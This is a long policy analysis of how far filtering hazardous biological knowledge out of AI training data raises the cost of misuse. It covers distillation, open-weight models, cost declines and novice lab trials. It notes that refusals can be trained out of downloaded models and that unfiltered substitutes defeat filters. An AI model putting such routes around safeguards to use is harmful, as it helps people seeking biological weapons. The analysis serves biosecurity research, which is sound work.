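The cost of a new capability falls fastest in its first year or two, partly because small models soon become able to do what only a large one could do at first. Developers often train small models by distillation, in which a large "teacher" model generates training material for a smaller "student". The student gains much of the teacher's reasoning skill but less of its factual knowledge. Distillation can therefore make a derivation cheaper without restoring the facts that a filter removed, though it may restore those too if the teacher contains them.

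### How distillation works

In the simplest version, a developer collects a large set of questions and has the teacher answer each one, writing out its reasoning. Software or another model discards the wrong answers. The student then learns to predict the remaining answers token by token, much as it learned from ordinary text in pretraining.

A developer who can run the teacher directly can give the student more information per token. The teacher assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the student can learn to reproduce all of these probabilities instead of only the token the teacher chose. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher assesses each token, so the student gets corrections to its own mistakes. Reflection trained one teacher for general capability and another for safety, then used this method to train its open-weight model Beam from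 both (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

Distillation can raise a small model's scores substantially. In data Epoch AI collected on models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a Qwen model of the same size, distilled from its large reasoning model R1. The distilled model scored 62%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge, the score rose only from 70% to 74%.

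### Why facts move less easily

Worked solutions on many subjects reinforce the same reasoning habits, such as testing a claim on a simple case, but a fact appears only in the answers that mention it. Among 100,000 worked physics problems, thousands will teach the student model to check its units, but perhaps none will state when a particular observatory opened.

Small models also have less room for facts. In experiments reported in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), models stored at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

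Ordinary training probably falls well short of that limit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Wikidata and Wikipedia differ in content, so the two estimates are not directly comparable, but they are very far apart.

Li used 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity to measure how much models know. He excluded questions whose answers a model could compute and asked about facts such as the founding years of institutions and the work of little-known researchers. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

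Newer models of the same size knew hardly any more than older ones. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Scores that developers had published for other tests show how different reasoning is:

| Test | Models | Gain per month at fixed size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
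| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |

Tuning to popular tests may explain part of the gain on GPQA Diamond, and the SimpleQA result is based on only ten models. But the results on Li's own questions, which he asked every model in the same way, support the same conclusion.

How often a fact appears in text also affects whether a model recalls it. Li found that no researcher with fewer than 50 citations was familiar to more than 15% of the models. Larger models recalled rarer facts, so a very large model may learn a fact from a handful of documents that a filter missed, while a small one may learn nothing from them. Casper and colleagues suspect that larger models need more thorough filtering, but the question is still open, and Li's results support them only indirectly because Li did not test filtered models.

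### What a student inherits from its teacher

If the teacher is unfiltered, a student model can learn a subject that was filtered out of its own training data from any answer that touches on it. Li found signs that even rare facts move between models this way. Models from different companies hardly ever give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. But when Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and a model from any of four other companies were both wrong, their answers matched 36% to 50% of the time. Li suspects that Baidu trained ERNIE on the outputs of several models. Outsiders can't verify this, but if invented facts can pass from teacher to student, real ones presumably can too.

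A developer who filters the pretraining text and then trains on an unfiltered teacher's answers has to filter those answers too, because even a small student can store the removed knowledge. Suppose a removed subject consists of 10,000 facts of 100 bits each. At 2 bits per parameter, they would fit in 500,000 parameters, less than 0.01% of a 7-billion-parameter model. Small models miss rare facts because those facts seldom appear in their training data, so a small model deliberately trained on a single subject could store it easily.

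A teacher model trained on filtered data can't pass on facts it doesn't have, so its students learn to reason without learning the removed subject. The developer gets several filtered models while paying to filter only one large one, but the students also make it cheaper for users to try to derive the removed knowledge.

That model may still be worse at derivation than its scores on reasoning benchmarks suggest, because derivation also requires knowledge of the surrounding science, and small models contain less of it. This science is ordinary and legal to read, so a user who knows which textbooks the model needs can make up for some of the gap by providing them.

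The limit on facts matters less for models that someone else hosts. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Li found that such a model's total parameter count predicts its knowledge better than its active parameter count does. But the price of a token depends mainly on the active parameters, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explain in a post on inference efficiency. Beam, for example, has 501 billion parameters but uses 23 billion per token. A hosted model of this type can have a large model's knowledge at a price closer to a small model's. On a home computer, the whole model has to fit into memory, so the limit is much tighter.

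### How far small models trail the frontier

In Li's summary of the "densing law", which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2025, capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given capability falls 11-fold a year, so a 6.5-billion-parameter model can match a 70-billion-parameter model from a year earlier. Gundlach and colleagues found a slightly slower fall, 5- to 10-fold a year, in the cost of a finished task.

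However, Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. That is a tenfold reduction in size in about three years, whereas the law predicts more than a thousandfold. An even smaller model from 2026 might also have matched the older one, but the example is a reason not to extend the law over several years. Li's results also suggest that the law doesn't apply to facts at all.

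Epoch AI measured the delay directly and found that a single high-end gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from six to 12 months earlier. The data end in August 2025 and can be used to compare results on GPQA Diamond with users' votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The table shows how long a model that fits on such a card took to match each leading model's score.

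| Leading model | Release | Months to match on GPQA Diamond | Months to match on LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview | November 2023 | 10 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 3 | 9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Not by August 2025 | Not by August 2025 |

Small models took longer to catch up in LMArena's user votes than on the science test, though some of them have no LMArena score, which may exaggerate the difference. The difference is consistent with Epoch's warning that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the delay may be somewhat longer in real use than on benchmarks. Deriving filtered knowledge resembles benchmark tasks even less than ordinary conversation does, so the delay there could be longer still.

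Open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or eight points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may understate how far behind the open models are.

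The gap also depends on the subject. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months for cyber tasks only. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, with Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. No comparable figure exists for deriving hazardous knowledge, but these are the nearest estimates of how long a capability is available only through a company's monitored service before anyone can download it.

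After that, the main constraint may be time. The hypothetical $50,000 derivation used 5 billion tokens. If a small model succeeded as often as a large one, and a gaming card produced 1,000 tokens a second by working on many attempts at once, the derivation would take 58 days. At 600 watts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $125. A small model would probably need more attempts than a large one, perhaps many more, but its owner could leave it running and nobody else would see what it was doing.

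Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) draws the general policy lesson that within a year of the leading models gaining a capability, most people will probably be able to use it without restrictions. That is a fair estimate for reasoning, but it is too pessimistic for rare facts, because a model that fits on a home computer can't recall as much as one 50 times its size.

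### How fast training gets cheaper

Catch-up efficiency is the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. It affects how many organisations could train their own unfiltered model if none were available to download.

Estimates range from a factor of about 3 to about 60. Epoch AI's review of 2025 attributes a factor of 3 to better training techniques and data. Another Epoch analysis, which separates the effect of better software from that of more compute in frontier models, gives about 6.

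Tracking only the model that reached each score with the least training compute gives much higher estimates. Among models released from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed for a fixed score on Artificial Analysis's index fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median score level and by 57 in a weighted average of all levels. However, the estimate for each level is based on only a few models, and these estimates range from 2 to 30,000. At one level, the series starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less about a week later, without any research breakthrough in between.

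Training compute also doesn't measure what the user pays. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to use because it wrote far more tokens at a similar price per token. A developer can save on training by having the model reason for longer, which shifts part of the cost to whoever runs it.

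This disagreement makes a large difference over two years. A model that costs $5 million to train today would then cost about $560,000 if the cost falls by a factor of 3 each year, $140,000 at a factor of 6, and $1,500 at a factor of 57. A small company could afford $560,000, and almost anyone could afford $1,500.

The highest factors are the least useful for predicting who could build an unfiltered model, because they partly reflect the help that later developers get from earlier models through distillation and model-written text. If the available teacher models lack knowledge of a subject, the cheap models trained on their outputs will lack it too, and anyone who wants a model that knows the subject still has to find suitable text about it.

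### What open-weight developers filter

A developer can truthfully claim to filter its pretraining data even if it removes nothing about hazardous subjects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists filtering harmful content among Beam's safety measures, but the steps it describes remove only duplicates, personal data, and pornographic or similarly explicit material. It leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

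Beam's test results fit that description. Reflection gave 13 open-weight models several biology tests that required them to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Some of the tests come closer than others to the knowledge that concerns biosecurity experts.

| Test | Expert reference | Best model | Beam | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General biology | 33% | 59% | 49% | 8 |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | 21% | 56% | 52% | Joint 3 |
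| Biology of special security concern | 31% | 61% | 61% | 1 |

Beam does relatively well in the last row, where we would expect it to do relatively badly if Reflection had filtered out hazardous biology. Its first place means little, because the top five models are within one percentage point of each other, but its score shows no sign of missing knowledge.

The other 12 models show no obvious gap either. All scored at least 48% on the last test, well above the expert reference. This suggests that none of their developers removed the subject as broadly as O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filtered models fell to chance on one test. The developers could still have used a narrow filter to remove details that the tests leave out on purpose.

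Z.AI helped write the framework in which Tse and colleagues recommend filtering, yet its GLM-5.2 came second on the last test and first on the one before it. Z.AI may have filtered other material, or the recommendation may apply only to later models, but filtering has not made GLM-5.2 noticeably ignorant of sensitive biology.

Most of these models also refuse only a minority of high-risk biology requests. In Reflection's tests, Muse Glimmer refused 77%, Beam 65% and gpt-oss-120b 61%, but none of the other ten refused more than 36%. Anyone can train the refusals out of a downloaded model, so even the highest refusal rate is a poor guide to what a determined user could get from it.

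### When an unfiltered substitute is free

A user who wants a missing fact will take the cheapest route to it. The cost that one developer's filter adds is therefore:

added cost = the lower of (cost of deriving the fact, cost of getting it from a substitute) − cost of recalling it from an unfiltered version

If an equally capable unfiltered model is free to download, getting the hazardous knowledge costs no more than running that model to recall it, so the filter adds nothing to the cost. Deriving the same knowledge with the filtered model might cost 50,000 dollars, but nobody would have a reason to pay that.

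Recall depends much more on a model's size than on its age, so a large open-weight model from 2025 can supply facts that a better model from 2027 lacks. The newer model can then reason with those facts, just as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions well when given the relevant passage. Filtering new models therefore does little to keep facts from users if an older downloadable model recalls them reliably. It helps more with skills and knowledge that older models have only partly learned, where a user could not tell a true answer from an invented one.

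Reflection justifies Beam's release by pointing to substitutes. Under its safety framework, a risk is "Limited" if the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Reflection gives Beam this rating in all four categories it assesses, which include biological and chemical weapons. It also ran a small trial comparing Beam with one substitute, Kimi K3. Twenty people without a scientific education, ten with each model, had five hours to plan a hazardous biological task. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi K3 users scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user earned about 85% of that group's points.

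The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but ten people per model are too few to show that. If a model substantially helped one novice in ten, there would still be about a 35% chance that it helped nobody in a group of ten. The one participant who did well is also harder to dismiss as an outlier because the concern is a rare but very harmful success. The trial is better evidence for the narrower claim that Beam is no worse than what people could already download, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

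The argument from substitutes is sound for a single release. But if every developer relies on it, none has a reason to filter, and each new model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. A series of releases could then greatly increase risk, even if no single release looked material.

Filtering would be more effective if all the leading open-weight developers did it, which would require international agreement. Eight of the 13 models in Reflection's comparison come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If only American developers filtered, an unfiltered Chinese model could offer similar capability within about a year.

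Even a single developer's filter can make a fact more expensive to derive if the fact is so rare that no downloadable model has learned it. By Li's relation between size and recall, open models will be able to recall such facts as they grow. The developer of the largest open-weight model may therefore be the first to choose whether an open model contains them. If it filters them out, they stay out of open models until another developer releases an unfiltered model of similar size.

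## Costs that do not fall with the price of tokens

A claim that a filtered model derives in an empirical science remains a hypothesis until someone tests it, and lower token prices don't reduce the cost of the test.

### When checking costs more than reasoning

If every candidate answer needs its own test, the formula for the cost of one success becomes:

expected cost of one success = (cost of tokens per candidate + cost of one test) ÷ share of candidates that are right

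In the earlier invented case, each candidate costs 500 dollars in tokens and 1% of candidates are right. The table shows the expected dollar cost of a success as tokens get cheaper.

| Token price | Checking is free | A test costs 1,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| One tenth | 5,000 | 105,000 |
| One hundredth | 500 | 100,500 |

If each test costs 1,000 dollars, a hundredfold fall in the token price divides the total cost by only about 1.5, and even with free tokens the tests would cost 100,000 dollars. A better model could reduce that to 10,000 dollars if 10% of its candidates were right, but for discoveries like those that Uzunoglu and colleagues analysed, there is a limit to how much reasoning can raise that share.

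Checking a result is close to free in mathematics, where software can verify the proof of an open problem. Code is almost as easy to check. A computer can run a program against a set of tests in seconds, although a program that passes may still contain errors that the tests don't cover.

Work in biology usually involves costs that do not fall with the price of tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes how the two companies connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to look for a cheaper way of making proteins outside living cells. Software checked that each proposed experiment made sense and that the robots could carry it out. The laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions over six months to find out which mixtures worked best. The search cut the cost of the test protein by 40%, but it needed a well-equipped laboratory and people to prepare and load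 the materials.

People may also have to decide which candidates to test. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, gives the example of Co-Scientist, a system that generates hypotheses. When researchers tested its suggested leukaemia drugs on cells, expert scientists guided the work and chose which experiments to run first. Someone without that expertise would have to test more candidates or pay an expert to choose.

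Lack of skill also makes each test less informative. Suppose a derived answer has a 10% chance of being right, and a skilled worker can make the experiment succeed 80% of the time if the answer is right. After one failure, the chance that the answer is right drops to about 2%. If a novice can make the experiment succeed only 5% of the time, a failure leaves the chance at about 9.5%. The novice has used the same materials and learned almost nothing, because the experiment would probably have failed even if the answer were right.

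### Novices in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that is the largest experiment on whether language models help beginners with such work. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled a virology laboratory workflow.

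The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen biological questions. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks.

| Measure | Models and internet | Internet only |
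|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by experts and forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the main outcome was far from statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

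They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that access to models makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the analysis gives an 86% probability of some benefit. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. A modest benefit is most plausible, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and users.

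Tokens were a trivial part of the cost. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or 148 hours each. Nine people in the two groups completed the core tasks, or one for about every 2,500 hours of attendance. The most tokens any participant used was 1.4 million, which would cost $14 at $10 per million. The researchers also provided the equipment and materials, which a person working alone would have to obtain.

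Spending more on tokens might not have helped these novices much. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey hands-on technique better than text. They also point out that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

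The trial indicates how much difficulty remains when people can get the relevant knowledge with almost no effort. It did not test derivation, because nobody had removed the subject from the models' training data. The models could recall relevant knowledge, and participants could look up the rest.

It also gives a rough limit on how much a filter could have reduced these users' success. The internet-only group had no language model, which is a greater handicap than having a filtered one. If removing the model reduces success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, filtering it should not reduce success by more than that. The limit applies only to tasks like these, for which people could find instructions online. A filter might matter more for knowledge that is hard to find.

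### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Lack of manual skill may not have been the only reason for the low completion rates. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND. In one core task they looked at, participants had to choose materials and a method before starting bench work. A model could make these choices by analysing data the participants already had.

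Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the group with models who had requested the right materials, but many had requested several options, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that only 29 had used suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Of these, 12 completed the task, a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% when calculated from the original 56.

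Sixty people in this group requested materials. If all of them had started from a correct plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did, and 35 would still have failed. The estimate of 25 is probably too high, because those who got the plan right may also have been better at the practical work. Bad advice and lack of skill both mattered, and better models can directly fix only the bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, so a new trial might show a larger benefit.

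Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people overrate it as a protection because they lump together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, but that adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years of experience and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years.

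The trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, more than the researchers had expected. But hardly anyone completed all three core tasks, so learning one technique is much easier than carrying out a whole workflow. Determined people may be able to acquire the basic skills, as Jia and colleagues argue, but they would still need time and materials, and cheaper tokens don't reduce the time required or the price of the materials.

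### What newer models change

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by mid-November 2026. Such trials are slow to organise. In a post for METR (2026), a senior author of the trial says it cost 1.9 million dollars and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The author also warns that such trials may understate what models can do in real use, because participants need time to learn to use them and other developers need time to build tools around them.

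Computer-based tests show much larger benefits. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biological tasks as novices with only the internet. On a virology troubleshooting test, according to Hindustan Times, novices using models scored 28%, while leading experts averaged 22%. The latest models scored 55% to 61% without a human. Part of the gap between novices using models and models working alone may come from differences between the models used, but the gap fits the finding that novices struggle to get good answers out of a model and to recognise them.

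High scores on questions about a field do not guarantee competence in the laboratory. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a study of laboratory agents whose performance on such questions did not reliably carry over to experimental work. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall writes that working scientists use AI a great deal, but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

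Developers' assessments of their models have nevertheless become less reassuring. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work.

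In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. It judges that the model falls short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but considers this much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thinks the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make chemical or biological weapons, though it is uncertain about this.

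These judgements rest partly on small tests. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons depends mostly on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts. A developer also has a commercial interest in finding its model safe enough to release, although this interest makes Anthropic's admission about well-resourced groups more credible.

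OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data from routine experiments, a skill that matters for checking derived answers. Everyday lab work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A model that could reliably explain a failure would make each test more informative, so the user would need fewer tests.

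Well-resourced groups already have laboratories and trained staff, so missing knowledge may be a larger share of what stops them. A filter could therefore matter more against them than against a novice. But they can also spend more on derivation, so the same token bill is a lower barrier for them.

### Machines in place of hands

Robots may eventually reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that turns written requests into experiments on DNA. Its users need less practical expertise than they would in an ordinary laboratory. But people built the laboratory, restocked it and stepped in when equipment failed, and its developers have not shown that novices could use it for dangerous work.

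Less specialised robots are still at an early stage. In *WetRobo* (2026), a coding agent controlled a robot that lifted the lid of a dish, removed a bottle cap and opened an incubator door. The agent removed the bottle cap in two laboratories, while a robot model trained on demonstrations from one of them succeeded there but failed in the other. Such progress could make physical work cheaper, but the savings would depend more on the cost and reliability of equipment than on the price of tokens.

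### Which costs a filter adds

Filtering can increase the number of answers that someone has to test. It does not create the need for equipment, materials and practical skill, since a user who gets the right answer from an unfiltered model needs them too. It also does not keep the hands-on work difficult if robots or better training make it easier.

Suppose one laboratory test costs 2,000 dollars and always gives a clear result. If an unfiltered model's recalled answers are right 80% of the time, testing costs an average of 2,500 dollars per correct answer. If a filtered model's derived answers are right 5% of the time, testing costs an average of 40,000 dollars per correct answer. The filter adds 37,500 dollars in laboratory costs per correct answer, plus the cost of the tokens used for derivation.

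Even if tokens were free, the added laboratory cost would still be 37,500 dollars. A better model that derived the right answer half the time would reduce it to 1,500 dollars. Where checking requires an experiment, the protection from filtering depends more on how often models derive the right answer than on what their tokens cost. The first 2,500 dollars would remain in either case. A developer who cited the low completion rates in Hong and colleagues' trial as evidence for its filter would be crediting the filter with a difficulty that users of unfiltered models also face.

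## Calculating how long the barrier lasts

A user with 500 dollars can't pay for a derivation that costs 50,000 dollars today, but could pay for it once the cost had fallen a hundredfold. If the cost C falls by the same annual factor F every year, it is C ÷ F^t after t years. The barrier ends when that equals the user's budget. Solving for t gives:

lifetime in years = ln(barrier height) ÷ ln(annual factor)

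Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a barrier height of 100 and an annual factor of 10, the lifetime is 4.61 ÷ 2.30, or two years. The table applies the formula to five of the rates of decline that researchers have found in the prices of tokens and finished tasks.

| Annual factor | What falls at this rate | Years for a height of 10 | Height of 100 | Height of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | Token price, whole market (Zhu) | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
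| 5 | Cost of a finished task, low estimate | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 10 | Cost of a finished task, high estimate | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 13 | Cost of a fixed score (Emberson and Roodman) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 40 | Token price, GPT-4's level on science questions | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The user with 500 dollars therefore has to wait between 15 months and nine years to afford the 50,000-dollar derivation. The 50,000 dollars is an invented figure, since nobody has measured what such a derivation costs.

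Epoch AI illustrates the factor of 13 with a new car whose price drops from 50,000 dollars to 296 in two years. *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite* repeats the comparison. A derivation that cost 50,000 dollars at first and got cheaper at that rate would cost less than 500 dollars after about 21 months.

### Choosing a rate without counting a saving twice

The factors of 5, 10 and 13 measure how fast the cost of a finished task falls. They already include the effects of better chips, distilled models, shorter reasoning and thinner profit margins, because all of these help determine the cheapest way to reach a given score. A forecaster who multiplied the factor of 10 by 3 to allow for distillation and shorter reasoning would count those savings twice. The factor would become 30, and the hundredfold barrier would seem to last 16 months instead of two years.

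The factors of 1.67 and 40 describe the price of a token, so a forecast based on them needs a separate allowance for the number of tokens. If models of the same capability needed half as many tokens each year, Zhu's 1.67 would become 3.3, and the hundredfold barrier would last 3.8 years instead of nine. If they needed twice as many each year, the derivation would get more expensive over time. Adding an allowance for better success rates requires more care, because a user who switches to a more capable model pays that model's price, which may not have fallen at all.

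Zhu tried to track the price per completed task directly, but the interval for each of the three resulting series includes both a rise and a fall. These series also cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data, so they can neither confirm nor refute the 13-fold decline. Even for token prices alone, the nine-year estimate is very uncertain, since the 95% interval around Zhu's rate corresponds to a lifetime of five to 42 years.

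The factor of 40 is the hardest to justify for a long derivation. In a note to its article on the persistence of inference costs, Epoch AI calls its older series of token prices less than ideal evidence on this question. The series doesn't account for reasoning models, and it is probably unusually vulnerable to benchmark contamination. The cost of some tasks has fallen even faster, though. If derivation followed the trend in *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a hundredfold barrier would last only about 13 months.

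### Rates that change along the way

The formula uses a constant rate, but Emberson and Roodman found in their Epoch AI report that costs fall by 66% a quarter when models first reach a level of performance and by 32% a quarter two years later. The next table uses a rate that falls evenly from 66% to 32% over those two years and then stays at 32%.

| Barrier height | Derivation has just become possible | Possible for two years already | Constant factor of 13 |
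|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 | 1.4 years | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 4.5 years | 2.7 years |

A hundredfold barrier lasts more than twice as long if models could already do the derivation two years ago than if the capability is new, because the steepest part of the price decline is over. Using the average rate of 13 overestimates how long a low barrier around a new capability will last and underestimates how long any barrier around an old one will.

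Prices also move in jumps. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. Then, on 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80% (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). For a derivation that Luna could do, that would have lowered a barrier from 100 to 20 in a day. At Zhu's average rate, the same change takes just over three years. A barrier with a calculated lifetime of two years could therefore stay almost unchanged for 18 months and then disappear.

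All the cost-per-task rates come from benchmarks. Developers compete on those but not on deriving filtered knowledge, so the cost of deriving it may fall more slowly. If that cost fell only by the factor of three a year that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, a hundredfold barrier would last 4.2 years. The published rates also assume that users always switch to the cheapest adequate model. Real users don't, so they save less, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* points out in its account of Epoch's report. Someone who badly wants one particular answer has more reason to keep switching than an ordinary customer does.

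Longer lifetime estimates require more extrapolation. Zhu's series covers only 18 months. Epoch's benchmark data begin in 2023, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the earlier part of its price curve is extrapolated. Other technologies have become cheaper over much longer periods, but far more slowly. According to Pplware's report of Epoch's comparison, prices fell by a factor of 1.16 a year for lithium-ion batteries from 1991 to 2024 and 1.84 a year for DNA sequencing from 2001 to 2025. A hundredfold barrier would last 31 years at the battery rate and seven and a half at the sequencing rate. AI prices may not follow either path, but they have more time to slow their decline before overcoming a thousandfold barrier. The table's estimate of three years for that barrier, at a tenfold annual decline, may therefore be too short.

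### Different budgets and fixed costs

A state that can spend 5 million dollars can already afford the 50,000-dollar derivation, so token prices don't delay it. If costs fall tenfold each year, a group with 5,000 dollars has to wait one year, and a person with 500 dollars has to wait two.

The difference between those two waits doesn't depend on the starting cost:

difference in waiting time = ln(larger budget ÷ smaller budget) ÷ ln(annual factor)

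If a derivation is currently too expensive for both the group and the person, the group will be able to afford it one year before the person can, whether it costs 50,000 dollars or 50 million. At Zhu's rate, the gap would be four and a half years. It is useful that the gap doesn't depend on the derivation's cost, because budgets are easier to estimate. If the group is known to be the main threat, however, the person's longer wait offers little reassurance.

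A project may also depend on several missing facts. If it needs 20, and each costs 50,000 dollars to derive, the total is 2,000 times a 500-dollar budget. That barrier lasts 3.3 years if prices fall by a factor of 10 each year, only 1.3 years longer than the barrier for a single fact.

Costs that don't fall with token prices, such as laboratory tests, have to be subtracted from the budget before the formula is applied. If testing costs 300 of the 500 dollars, 200 dollars are left for tokens and the barrier height rises from 100 to 250. The barrier then lasts about five months longer if token prices fall by a factor of 10 each year. If testing costs more than 500 dollars, the total stays over budget however far token prices fall.

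### If no model can do it yet

All of these lifetimes assume that some model can already complete the derivation at a price. METR (2026) makes the same point about measuring cost at a fixed score, which gives a finite number only if the model can reach that score. Until a model can, there is no price to fall, and the formula needs another term:

total delay = wait for a capable model + ln(first cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln(annual factor)

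If the first capable model arrives in 18 months and the derivation initially costs 50,000 dollars, a user with 500 dollars has to wait 3.5 years from today, assuming prices fall by a factor of 10 per year. A forecaster who counted price declines from today would predict two years. Declines during the first 18 months don't help this user because they apply only to models that can't do the derivation.

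Outside observers can't easily tell which part of the delay a user is in. METR describes a common practice of raising a model's token limit until its success rate stops improving. If the rate levels off at zero, a larger budget for the same model is unlikely to help. If it is still rising at the largest budget tested, the barrier is at least partly price. But the test would need many attempts to detect rare successes, and METR notes that some models' scores may never level off.

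Models will never be able to derive an arbitrary fact, however long we wait. A fact that follows from known principles could become derivable with any new model release, as the solutions to two of the open Erdős problems did with GPT-6 Astra.

### The cheapest route sets the barrier

Because a user takes the cheapest route to the missing knowledge, the height of the barrier is really:

barrier height = cost of the cheapest route ÷ budget

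If an unfiltered open-weight model can recall the fact for a cent, the barrier height for the 500-dollar user is far below 1, whatever derivation costs. The same is true if the user can find the fact on a web page.

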